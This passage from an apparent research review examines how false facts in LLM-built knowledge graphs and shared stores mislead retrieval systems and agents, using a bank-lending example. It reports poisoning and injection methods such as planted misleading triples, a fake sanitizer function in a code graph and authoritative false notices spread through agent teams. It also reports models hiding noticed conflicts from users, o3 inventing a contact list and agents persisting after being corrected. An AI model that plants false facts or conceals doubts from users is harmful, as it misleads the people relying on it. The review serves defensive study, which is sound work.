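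The random errors that researchers commonly simulate did not distort measurements of the graph even in the same direction as the real errors. Simulations based on the observed error patterns did better on direction but overstated the size of the distortion at least fourfold. The 48% figure is therefore a rough guide at best. Cai and O'Connor also found that, when extraction was good, errors barely affected most measurements of the whole graph. But those measurements average over hundreds or thousands of edges, whereas the bank's decision about Boreal depends on a single edge.

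### Experiments with corrupted graphs

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, planted errors in graphs that GPT-4o-mini had built, then had the same model answer questions that required several facts. In one set of tests, they made relations too general ("nominated for" became "associated with"), attached them to the wrong entity (Marie Curie's birthplace became Paris) or reversed them (a mother became her son's child). In another, they removed edges or deleted details such as dates. They altered 10% to 50% of the triples.

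The four existing retrieval systems in the study became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Accuracy generally fell faster when the errors were within two steps of the entities in the question than when they were spread over the whole graph. Even the lowest error rate tested, 10%, is about four times DualGraph's total anomaly rate, so these tests are better evidence of which errors matter than of how much harm to expect in ordinary use.

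Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, planted far fewer errors but chose them to target particular questions. They added at most 20 triples per question to an existing graph, linking the question's subject to plausible wrong answers. As a control, they added the same number of triples around the same subject but chose the other entity at random. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that were correct with the share of correct answers it found.

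| System | Original graph | Random false triples | Misleading false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

The random triples had little effect, although they were just as false and as close to the question's subject. The misleading ones often added wrong answers without removing the right one. For example, RoG originally answered Spanish when asked which language people speak in the place where Michelle Bachelet held office. With the misleading triples planted, it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

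RoG used a specialized version of Llama 2, but more capable general models did not solve the problem. The score still fell from 61.3 to 37.3 when GPT-4 wrote RoG's answers, and from 57.7 to 33.0 when DeepSeek-V3 did. The tested systems retrieved at least one misleading triple for more than 90% of questions, but they did not always use what they retrieved. On a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer in only about half the cases where it had retrieved one.

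### Designs that tolerate bad edges

Ma and colleagues also built a system, CS-RAG, whose accuracy stayed nearly constant at every level of corruption. It breaks a question into single relations and looks for edges that match each one. It then scores the candidates, converts the scores into probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, and calculates the effective number of candidates:

N_eff = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + …)

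Two equally likely candidates give a value of 2, while three with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.2. If the value exceeds a threshold, CS-RAG stops following the graph for that relation and searches the original text. The threshold ranges from 1.5 to 2.0, depending on the group of questions.

This also worked on graphs that were poor to begin with. On a set of Wikipedia questions, the existing system HippoRAG2 scored 22.8 when the small model Qwen-3-1.7B had built the graph and 66.2 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had. CS-RAG scored 66.4 and 70.6, respectively. (These F1 scores measure the overlap between the words of the given and correct answers.) However, on another set of questions, with a graph built by GPT-4o-mini, the existing system GFM-RAG beat CS-RAG by 76.9 to 71.0.

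Much of CS-RAG's robustness comes from relying less on the graph. On the Wikipedia questions, only 16% of steps passed its check with the weakest graph, compared with 60% with the graph from Gemini. Even when a step passes, CS-RAG gives the answering model the source passages behind the chosen edges, and the experimenters had left those passages intact. A conclusion that an agent writes back to the graph may have no source passage behind it.

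The check also measures how clearly one candidate stands out, not whether it is true. If Acme is the only company that Boreal appears to own, N_eff is 1, the best possible value. CS-RAG would then retrieve the original news item, and the answering model could still detect that the companies were only in talks. It could not detect this in a system that passed on the triple alone.

Another approach is to clean the graph before anyone queries it. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) merged duplicate entities and removed triples that a language model rated as unreliable. They used Qwen3-235B and four graph retrieval methods. The graphs shrank by about 40%. A judge model rated answers from the cleaned graphs better in most comparisons, though its overall preference for them ranged only from 50.0% to 58.4%.

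The judge rated qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity, not factual accuracy, so this is weak evidence about false facts. Most of the benefit came from merging duplicates. The filter scored each triple without its source, so it probably would not have rejected (Boreal, owns, Acme). On two of the four datasets, the answers stayed about as good even after merging removed 70% of the entities. Apparently, a lot of false merging does little harm to answers to broad questions, but it would make the answer unreliable for a question about whether Acme's finance director has a fraud conviction.

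Graph retrieval can also help a model cope with irrelevant documents. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini build a small graph from the documents retrieved for each question. When GPT-3.5 had to combine information from several documents and 40% of the material was noise, its accuracy was 34% with plain retrieval and 71% to 78% with four versions of GraphRAG. GPT-4o-mini already scored 80% without a graph and gained little from one.

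The results reversed when the documents contained planted false facts. GPT-4o-mini answered 71% of questions correctly with plain retrieval but between 0% and 35% with the graphs. The version that scored zero was told to use only the supplied information, so its score partly reflects the model following that instruction. The other three still did much worse than plain retrieval. This may be because turning a document into triples removes context that would have made the false statement look suspicious, but Amamou and colleagues did not test this.

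### Harmless noise and harmful false facts

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, October 2026), a benchmark, compares types of corruption more systematically, but in text retrieval rather than graphs. The researchers wrote a short reference article for each of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, then planted four kinds of error in copies of the articles. Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. The table shows the percentage correct for each type of error, averaged over three levels of severity.

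| Model | No documents | Clean | Off-topic filler | Number typos | Contradictions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 92.2 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 65.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 31.7 | 27.2 |

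Off-topic filler lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. When the articles gave a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, all five models scored lower than they had with no documents. A higher score without documents did not reliably protect a model from this effect. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but 45 points lower when the articles gave wrong answers.

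The small effect of number typos could be falsely reassuring, because the experimenters left the correct answer in those articles and changed only other figures. In the bank's graph, the number is often the answer, so a wrong loan amount would belong in the last column.

When the models could retrieve clean and corrupted articles together, they recovered much of their accuracy and scored between 75% and 95%. Corrupted copies outnumbered clean ones by 12 to 1 in that test, but half of the corrupted copies contained only typos or filler. If a graph stores each fact only once and that copy is false, there is no clean copy to retrieve. The benchmark's absolute scores may not carry over to other settings, because all its questions are multiple-choice and one model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote all the corruptions.

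These experiments suggest that a false fact is most harmful when it lies on the route from the question to the answer and supplies a plausible answer of the right kind. Zhao and colleagues' random triples were close to the subject but rarely led to such an answer, and the filler in RAGStress did not supply one. A correct version nearby may let the model detect the conflict. The triple (Boreal, owns, Acme) lies on the route for any question about lending to Boreal's group, it names a real borrower, and the graph probably contains nothing that contradicts it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted false claims about a subject in a graph and directed nine models to query the graph on that subject. The models accepted the claims in all 269 valid trials.

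## Why an agent believes what the graph returns

When the bank's risk agent queries the graph for the companies Boreal owns, it receives only the triple (Boreal, owns, Acme), without the news item it came from or any sign that it could be wrong. The agent has probably never seen another account of who owns Acme.

Believing the result is usually sensible. Developers give agents tools to look up what the model does not know, and an agent that doubted every answer would get little done. As a result, an agent tends to accept a false triple as readily as a true one. Experiments suggest that this happens more because the agent has nothing to compare the triple with than because the triple lacks a source.

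### What the agent already knows

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted errors in what three tools returned to 14 models. The tools were a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran calculations. The study did not test a graph. When the errors were plausible, the models repeated them in 68% of cases for search, 40% for summaries and 36% for calculations.

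The models relied on the tools more when their training data was less likely to contain the relevant facts. For search, they repeated 60% of the errors about facts that never change and 77% of those about facts that change quickly. For summaries, the rate was 24% for well-known older papers and 55% for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended.

Answering a question correctly without search gave a model only partial protection, as it still switched to the false answer 56% of the time. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered results.

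An agent that knows nothing about the subject is in a worse position. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models questions about Wikidata along with part of the graph, then swapped that part for one belonging to a different question. The models could also use their own knowledge. After the swap, their average F1 score fell from 63 to 23 out of 100. They scored 55 on questions they could answer unaided and less than 1 on the rest. The swapped-in triples were irrelevant to the question and did not contradict the right answer, so the test shows how much the models relied on memory, but not how they would treat a convincing falsehood. A bank's lending records are private, so a model has no memory of them to rely on.

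Many systems also tell the model to answer using only the facts supplied. This instruction may stop the model from inventing things, but it also discourages the model from using knowledge that might expose an error in the graph.

Agents sometimes notice a problem and repeat the false content anyway. When Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, repeated a false result from the calculation tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and included the correct number in 64%, but it warned the user in only 7%. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a similar case with an error planted in a team's text memory. GPT-5.4-nano worked out the correct price, $4,210.78, but chose $4,738.42 because a stored record of the team's past work supported it.

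Telling agents how reliable a result is helps only a little. Yang and colleagues labeled altered search results by reliability and told six models to take the labels into account. The models repeated the false content in 75% of cases with no label or a "High" label, and in 70% with a "Low" label.

### The Oracle Poisoning experiment

The most direct test with a knowledge graph is the Oracle Poisoning study, which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues published in May 2026. Their graph represents software code. Many of its nodes are functions (small units of code), and its edges show which functions call which. An agent can use such a graph to check whether a program cleans what users type before passing it to a database. If the program does not, an attacker may be able to insert their own commands, a weakness called SQL injection.

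The researchers added to the graph a short chain of functions that passed user input through a cleaning function that did not exist in the real software. Before the change, an agent found nothing in the graph and correctly answered that it could not confirm any protection. After the change, it followed the chain and concluded that the software appeared to be protected.

The researchers then ran this test 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had a single tool, which queried the graph, and had to answer yes or no with a brief justification. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. The tool returned a stored copy of the false result, whatever the query. When the researchers repeated the test with a live database, the outcome was almost the same.

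The 100% acceptance rate includes six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers that the raters first classed as mixed. They later counted these as acceptance because the answers endorsed the claim and only added caveats. If those six are not counted as acceptance, the rate falls to 98% overall (263 of 269) and to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A bigger limitation is that each model's 30 trials all repeat one question about one false fact. The trials show that the model answers this question consistently, but they are weak evidence about other facts. The researchers partly addressed this with a second scenario, in which the graph listed a fake new version of a software package. The nine models accepted the fake version in all 270 trials.

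The result was different in a third scenario, where the graph presented obviously insecure code as an established pattern. Three models accepted it in at most 20% of trials (ten per model). The models could recognize bad code from their training, but they had to rely on the graph to know whether a particular function existed, much as an agent would to know who owns Acme.

The study did not test people, so it does not show that AI agents are unusually gullible. A human analyst who saw only the same query result might also have answered yes.

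### How the question is worded

A yes/no question encourages acceptance. When the researchers instead asked three models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 30 trials per model.

This large drop does not show that the models detected the false function. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues explain that an open question leads to a hedged analysis instead of a verdict, and a hedged answer does not count as acceptance. Such an analysis could describe the cleaning step as real and still recommend further checks.

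The bank's risk agent has to give a yes or no answer on whether Boreal exceeds its lending limit. An agent writing a general profile of Boreal would have more room to hedge, but it could still list Acme as a subsidiary.

### Tool results and pasted text

The way a claim reaches the model can matter too. GPT-5.1 rejected the false security claim in all 30 trials when the researchers pasted it into the prompt as text, and accepted it in all 30 when a tool returned it. Other models and tasks show no such pattern. Bronder (2026) made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 5 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, using invented colour codes. The table shows how often models accepted planted errors in each form.

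| Study | False content | Model | From a tool | As text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues | Security claim | GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues | Security claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% |
| Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues | Security claim | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Search results | Average of six | 75% | 77% |
| Yang and colleagues | Summaries | Average of six | 39% | 37% |
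| Yang and colleagues | Calculations | Average of six | 40% | 2% |
| Bronder | Colour codes | Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 100% |

The gap for calculations may be large because the prompt included an instruction to use the tool when it was available, while a model that receives a number as text can do the arithmetic itself.

GPT-5.1's reversal is also hard to interpret because the two versions of the test used different prompts as well as different channels. In a separate set of 20 trials, GPT-5.1 always accepted the pasted claim when the function names had a prefix marking them as part of a security test. One would expect such a prefix to make a model more suspicious, so GPT-5.1's resistance to pasted text seems fragile. In a further experiment, the channel had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which always accepted the claim in a user's message but accepted it only 75% of the time as plain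 text in a message marked as a tool result.

Not every model, therefore, gives tool results special authority. But a developer who tests an agent by pasting false facts into a prompt may get a different result from the one the agent produces in use.

Bronder's first two experiments are more relevant to write-back. Claude Opus 5 had to name the code assigned to an item or abstain. When a false code appeared only in an earlier statement by the assistant, the model adopted it in none of 46 scorable trials. When the same kind of claim came back as a stored record, the model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. An agent's unchecked guess could similarly gain credibility just by passing through a database.

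However, the model had no evidence against the record, and its task was to retrieve that record, so using the code was reasonable. In the later experiment shown in the table, the prompt included advance notice of both the tool result and the pasted record, and the difference disappeared. Bronder also tried marking the stored record as unchecked. The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and when the record was correct, it gave the right answer in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 for the unmarked record.

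### What makes agents doubt a false fact

In the Oracle Poisoning study, three models each rejected the false function in all 20 trials when it had a plainly suspicious name. When it had an ordinary name but some visible inconsistency, they accepted it 15% to 32% of the time. When it fitted in with the rest of the graph, all three accepted it every time, again counting Claude's mixed answers as acceptance.

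Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tried putting warnings in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The warnings were instructions to verify every tool response and treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged the warnings in their reasoning but still accepted the false claim. The researchers report no measurable effect but give no rates.

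Yang and colleagues did find a modest effect from a more specific instruction, which told models to investigate conflicting results with further tool calls. Models given this instruction repeated 70% of false search results, down from 75%, and 30% of false calculations, down from 40%. Their accuracy hardly changed when the tools were right. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge cut the share of false search results they repeated to 68%, but it also lowered their accuracy from 94% to 91% when the results were correct.

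A general request to be sceptical made models doubt true and false data alike. After each answer, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked the model to review its evidence critically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns in every trial, GPT-5-mini in 97% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%, and each model's rate was the same for false and genuine data.

The three models did much better when asked whether an attacker might have inserted the specific false function, catching it in 97% to 100% of trials with the tool. But asking this requires already suspecting the right fact. The study also reports no false-alarm rate for the question, and a model that doubts genuine data after a vague prompt might well do so after a specific one.

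Showing the agent an earlier snapshot of the graph helped when the snapshot lacked the false function, because the agent could see that the function was new. It did not help when the researchers had changed an existing function's details. Three models accepted such changes in 97% to 100% of trials, apparently because software changes all the time. Companies change owners too, so a new "owns" edge between Boreal and Acme would look like an ordinary purchase.

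The most promising result came from giving agents a second tool that searched the source code, where the false function did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then never accepted the false claim in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of its eight valid trials (25%). Most often, the agents pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. These samples are very small, and the second tool gave an unusually clear answer. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) supports this result with tests in which security agents read false write-ups. Whether the agents believed the write-ups depended partly on whether they could access contradicting evidence.

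A lack of supporting evidence is less effective at making an agent doubt a false fact. In one test, an agent found no trace of the false function in the project's work records, but kept its conclusion because it reasoned that such records do not cover every change.

For the bank, the equivalent of the source code would be an official company register, which the agent would still have to consult. Bronder found that Claude Opus 5 used a reliable checking tool in all 144 conversations where it had one, and gave no false answers, but checking carried no penalty and the prompt included an invitation to do it. In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents could open only two of six records and usually missed the one they needed.

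Read-only access was the only measure in the Oracle Poisoning study that fully blocked the main attack, because it prevented anyone from changing the graph through the query tool. It would not prevent the Boreal error, because the extracting agent needs permission to write to the graph.

### Newer models

The nine models in the Oracle Poisoning study date from 2024 to early 2026. The closest tests of later models use text instead of a graph. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 search results altered to include a plausible false answer. The models repeated that answer in 49% to 59% of the cases where they received it. On questions they had answered correctly without search, the rate was 33% to 40%. Each model answered only 90 questions under each condition, so the differences between models mean little.

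These rates are lower than the averages for the study's main group of mostly smaller models. *DenialRAG* (2026) also found that all five kinds of planted text it tested were less effective on four frontier models than on four cheaper ones, although resistance did not rise steadily from one OpenAI model to the next.

How often a model accepts what it reads can also vary widely by subject. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 received outdated documents on questions it usually answered correctly without them. It followed the outdated document in 74 of 83 medical cases, but in only 12 of 46 legal cases and 2 of 18 coding cases. The samples outside medicine are small, but a single acceptance rate for a model could be misleading.

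### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these experiments used false content designed to be believable. Agents might catch hallucinated facts more often, because nobody designed those to be believable, and the results for crude fakes suggest that agents would catch some.

*Ranked by the Matcher* (2026) gives an idea of what natural errors look like. An automatic validator checked facts that models had extracted from 149 security threat reports, and it made 1,069 corrections, rejections and warnings. Of these, 104 were for relations between types of thing that cannot be related, and 17 were for entities linked to themselves. An agent might well notice either kind. Another 58 were for relations with their direction reversed, which are harder to spot, and only 15 were for invented entities.

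These checks remove the most obvious errors, so the errors left in a graph will tend to be plausible. (Boreal, owns, Acme) would pass the checks, and it is much more like the planted function that every model accepted than the one with the suspicious name.

However, experimenters plant an error where an agent will retrieve it when answering their question, while most natural errors concern things that nobody asks about. The 269 trials are therefore evidence about what happens once an agent has retrieved a plausible false fact, but not about how often agents will retrieve one in ordinary use.

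Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested a tool that made its own mistakes. Their agent, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, had to sort papers in a citation network into 40 categories. It could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to predict a paper's category from its place in the network. The agent's instructions were to use the tool but not to copy the answer, yet its answer matched the tool's prediction in 98% to 99% of cases.

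For papers whose neighbours mostly belonged to other categories, the tool was right only 30% of the time, but the agent agreed with it 98% of the time. Following the tool was still better than ignoring it, because the agent was right only 16% of the time on its own. The tool also offered an anomaly score, meant to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong, but in 83% of all queries the agent read the predicted category and made no further call.

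## How a false fact passes from agent to agent

In 2025, four AI agents spent four days searching for a contact list that had never existed. They belonged to the AI Village, a project in which the research group AI Digest gives agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents then tried to recover the missing names. Several people told them the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

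In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky says every agent lost more than eight hours and blames "sycophantic agreement", a tendency to go along with what others say. That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it. The agents also could not easily establish that the list did not exist, since a file that nobody can find might only be lost. Tekofsky treats the Village as proof that this can happen and warns against generalizing from it. AI Digest later removed o3 because it kept spreading invented information. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had not invented resources in this way when Tekofsky wrote.

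A false fact can reach other agents by three routes. In a direct handoff, one agent passes its output to the next, as o3 did when it sent Sonnet to find the list. In a discussion among peers, agents read one another's statements and revise their own, as in the Village's group chat. In write-back, an agent saves the claim to a shared store, where others can read it long after the conversation that produced it. The bank's agents rely on write-back to a shared graph, but researchers have tested all three routes mainly with messages and stored text rather than graphs.

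### Direct handoffs

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim in agents' messages like an infection. Their model is

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, and the product covers every agent j whose output i reads. β is the chance that agent i adopts the claim from one colleague who relies on it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again in a given round. The first half of the equation describes agents that keep the claim, and the second half describes new adopters. If β is 0.5, an agent that reads one convinced colleague adopts the claim half the time. An agent that reads three adopts it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.

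While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

β ρ(A) > δ

A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the agents' messages feed back into one another. ρ(A) equals n − 1 in a group of n agents who all read each other. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to the decentralized groups they observed. With four such agents, the left side is 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, more than 40 times the right side, so a false claim should start spreading immediately.

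The criterion is less useful for a one-way chain like the bank's. Nothing flows back to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, however credulous the agents are. But a claim can do harm without multiplying. The fitted β for a layered team was 0.92, and at that value the claim would survive the three handoffs from the bank's extracting agent to its reviewing agent about 78% of the time (0.92³), if each agent acted once. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

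They then tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in some teams with a reviewer.

This overstates the danger from ordinary mistakes, because developers design agents to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers put a false claim in an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the final product. The main exception was one set of tasks in the framework MetaGPT, where it did so 46.7% of the time. Claims worded to sound authoritative or urgent succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. A hallucinated triple has no such wording, but the risk agent receives it as an answer from a database that the agent's developer chose,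 rather than as an ordinary message from another agent.

The spread also depended heavily on which agent received the false claim. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a supervisor distributes the work, a claim planted with the supervisor infected the whole team. A claim planted with an ordinary worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A shared graph is much like the supervisor in this respect, because every agent reads from it.

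Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. Their evidence is that corrections in round two came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, and corrections in round six came after 3.9. But this measure counts the false material that accumulated before the correction, so it would rise with any delay. It does not show that agents resisted the later corrections more.

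Finally, the researchers built a layer that splits each message into single claims before delivery and tracks the lineage of each claim. The layer passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns claims that contradict them to the sender. The remaining claims are unconfirmed, and their treatment depends on the mode. The strictest mode checks all of them against outside evidence, the balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, and the fastest mode checks none and passes them on tagged as uncertain. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the planted claim.

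| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Product also usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Layer, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Layer, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, a filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

The 32% is the result for agents that check themselves. In a separate test with no defence, only about 2% of runs avoided the false claim. Some results were below the averages. For example, the fastest mode succeeded in only 58% of LangGraph runs when the claim sounded authoritative. Blocking was essential, since success fell to 3% when the layer only flagged claims.

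The fastest mode did surprisingly well without outside evidence, given that reliability labels on search results barely changed what agents believed in the experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues. The layer also blocked contradictions, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of the tags. In the bank, the layer would probably tag (Boreal, owns, Acme) as uncertain, but it would tag most new, correct facts the same way.

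### Discussion among peers

Groups often outvote a mistaken member, which can make discussion look more useful than it is. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of voting and discussion separately in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three copies of the same model (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) debated commonsense, factual and moral questions for up to five turns. The experimenters put a misleading passage in the prompts of one, two or all three copies, but told none of them to deceive. For comparison, three more copies read the same passages and answered separately, and the majority answer counted as the group's.

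With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the simple vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the vote for GLM and GPT-OSS, though the gains were less consistent for Llama. Even so, a group whose agents had all read the false passage did 16 to 45 points worse than a single agent that hadn't read it.

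The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often and sometimes spoke last. When other agents disagreed with it, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. The group adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. All of these debates used passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so the results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

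Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured how the rate of false claims changes during a discussion. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' answers from the round before. The amplification factor is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. It was 0.94 for undisturbed groups, where all errors arose naturally, so discussion slightly reduced errors.

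The factor rose above 1 when the experiment included an attack. It was 1.28 with one compromised agent and 1.45 with a fact-checker biased towards accepting unsupported claims. It was only 1.12 with two compromised agents that repeated the same falsehood, which is odd if one expects a claim to gain strength as more agents repeat it.

Jamshidi models the chance that one agent adopts another's claim as

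P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

where c is the speaker's confidence, D is how far the two agents disagree, S is the structural influence that the network gives the speaker, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula implies that confident agents in central positions spread the most errors. Under attack, the amplification factor was indeed highest in networks with hubs (1.45), followed by fully connected groups (1.37) and rings (1.18). However, at least in the defended version of the system, the same formula decides which messages an agent receives, so these results are not an independent test of it.

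Agents can also converge without argument. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes research by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues. The researchers showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their prompts did not mention following the majority, but most models tended to switch to the more popular option. Small leads could grow until the whole group agreed.

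According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, agents conform less to the majority as groups grow, so large groups can split into factions. The models that reason best do not split, even in the largest groups, which have more than a thousand agents. More capable models may therefore reach a shared answer more easily, but the experiment measured agreement, and the shared answer could be false.

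### Write-back to a shared store

The closest test of the bank's arrangement used a searchable collection of articles instead of a graph. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, instructed one of six agents, the fabricator, to promote a false claim. The other five had to judge the claim for themselves. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, as did any agent that had come to accept the claim.

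The 540 claims all concerned things that do not exist, such as an extra member of a real pop group. When asked about the claims on their own, the ten models accepted 0% to 9% of them. By the end of the ten rounds, the acceptance rate among agents other than the fabricator was 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom.

Agents picked up the false fact mainly from the shared store, in this case the web. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85.0% when agents could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only message each other, and 6.6% when they had only their private memories. With all three, it was 84.4%. For most models, who could message whom hardly affected final acceptance, though it changed how quickly agents accepted the false fact. Jamshidi had found large differences between networks. The network probably mattered less in the later experiment because every agent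 could find the false articles directly.

The fabricator's own articles were enough to keep acceptance high even when the five ordinary agents published nothing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a shared store spreads whatever someone puts in it, but weaker evidence that agents add to the problem by writing their conclusions back to it.

Yu and colleagues also removed the fabricator after the claims had spread, leaving its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. They tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. If the result holds more widely, the bank would gain little by switching off the agent that wrote (Boreal, owns, Acme), because the triple would stay in the graph.

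### How one source comes to look like several

In the Boreal case, all four agents treat Boreal as the owner of Acme. Their agreement rests on one reading of one news item, so it is weaker support than it appears. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that people take agreement among reviewers as evidence that a conclusion is sound when the reviewers reached it independently.

Agreement among agents is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose an agent writes "owns" for 95% of completed purchases and for 5% of those still under negotiation. One such report multiplies the odds that the purchase is complete by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Three reports from agents that use separate sources and make independent errors would multiply the odds by 19³ = 6,859. If the second and third agents only read the first one's triple, the odds should still be multiplied by only 19.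 Agents may mistake such copies for independent evidence, as in the infection model that Xie and colleagues use, where each convinced agent gets a separate chance to persuade another even if they all copied the same message.

Agents are more likely to accept a false answer when more agents support it, though much of the effect comes from the first one. In *When Agents “Misremember” Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions after reading scripted messages from other agents who all supported the same wrong answer. With one such agent, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku got about 37% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong. Seven agents raised this to about 56%, and adding more made little difference.

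When the agents played assigned roles, such as an authority or a doubter who is later persuaded, their influence peaked at six agents and then declined. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group looks suspicious. However, they inferred this from how influence rose and fell with group size, and it may not apply to a database that returns the same fact each time.

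Articles had a similar effect. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when only one of ten search results contained it. More false pages generally raised the rate, but it had little room left to rise. Repetition is perhaps most dangerous where software counts it as confirmation. OpenKAGE counts confirmations, but its agents played in separate Minecraft worlds, so their evidence was partly independent. If the bank did the same, the risk agent and the reviewing agent would each add a confirmation without having seen the news item.

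A shared source can also make agents behave alike. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varies how many of the retrieved documents trading agents share. As its title indicates, it links greater overlap to herding. When agents all query one graph, what they retrieve overlaps about as much as possible.

### Summaries that lose the doubt

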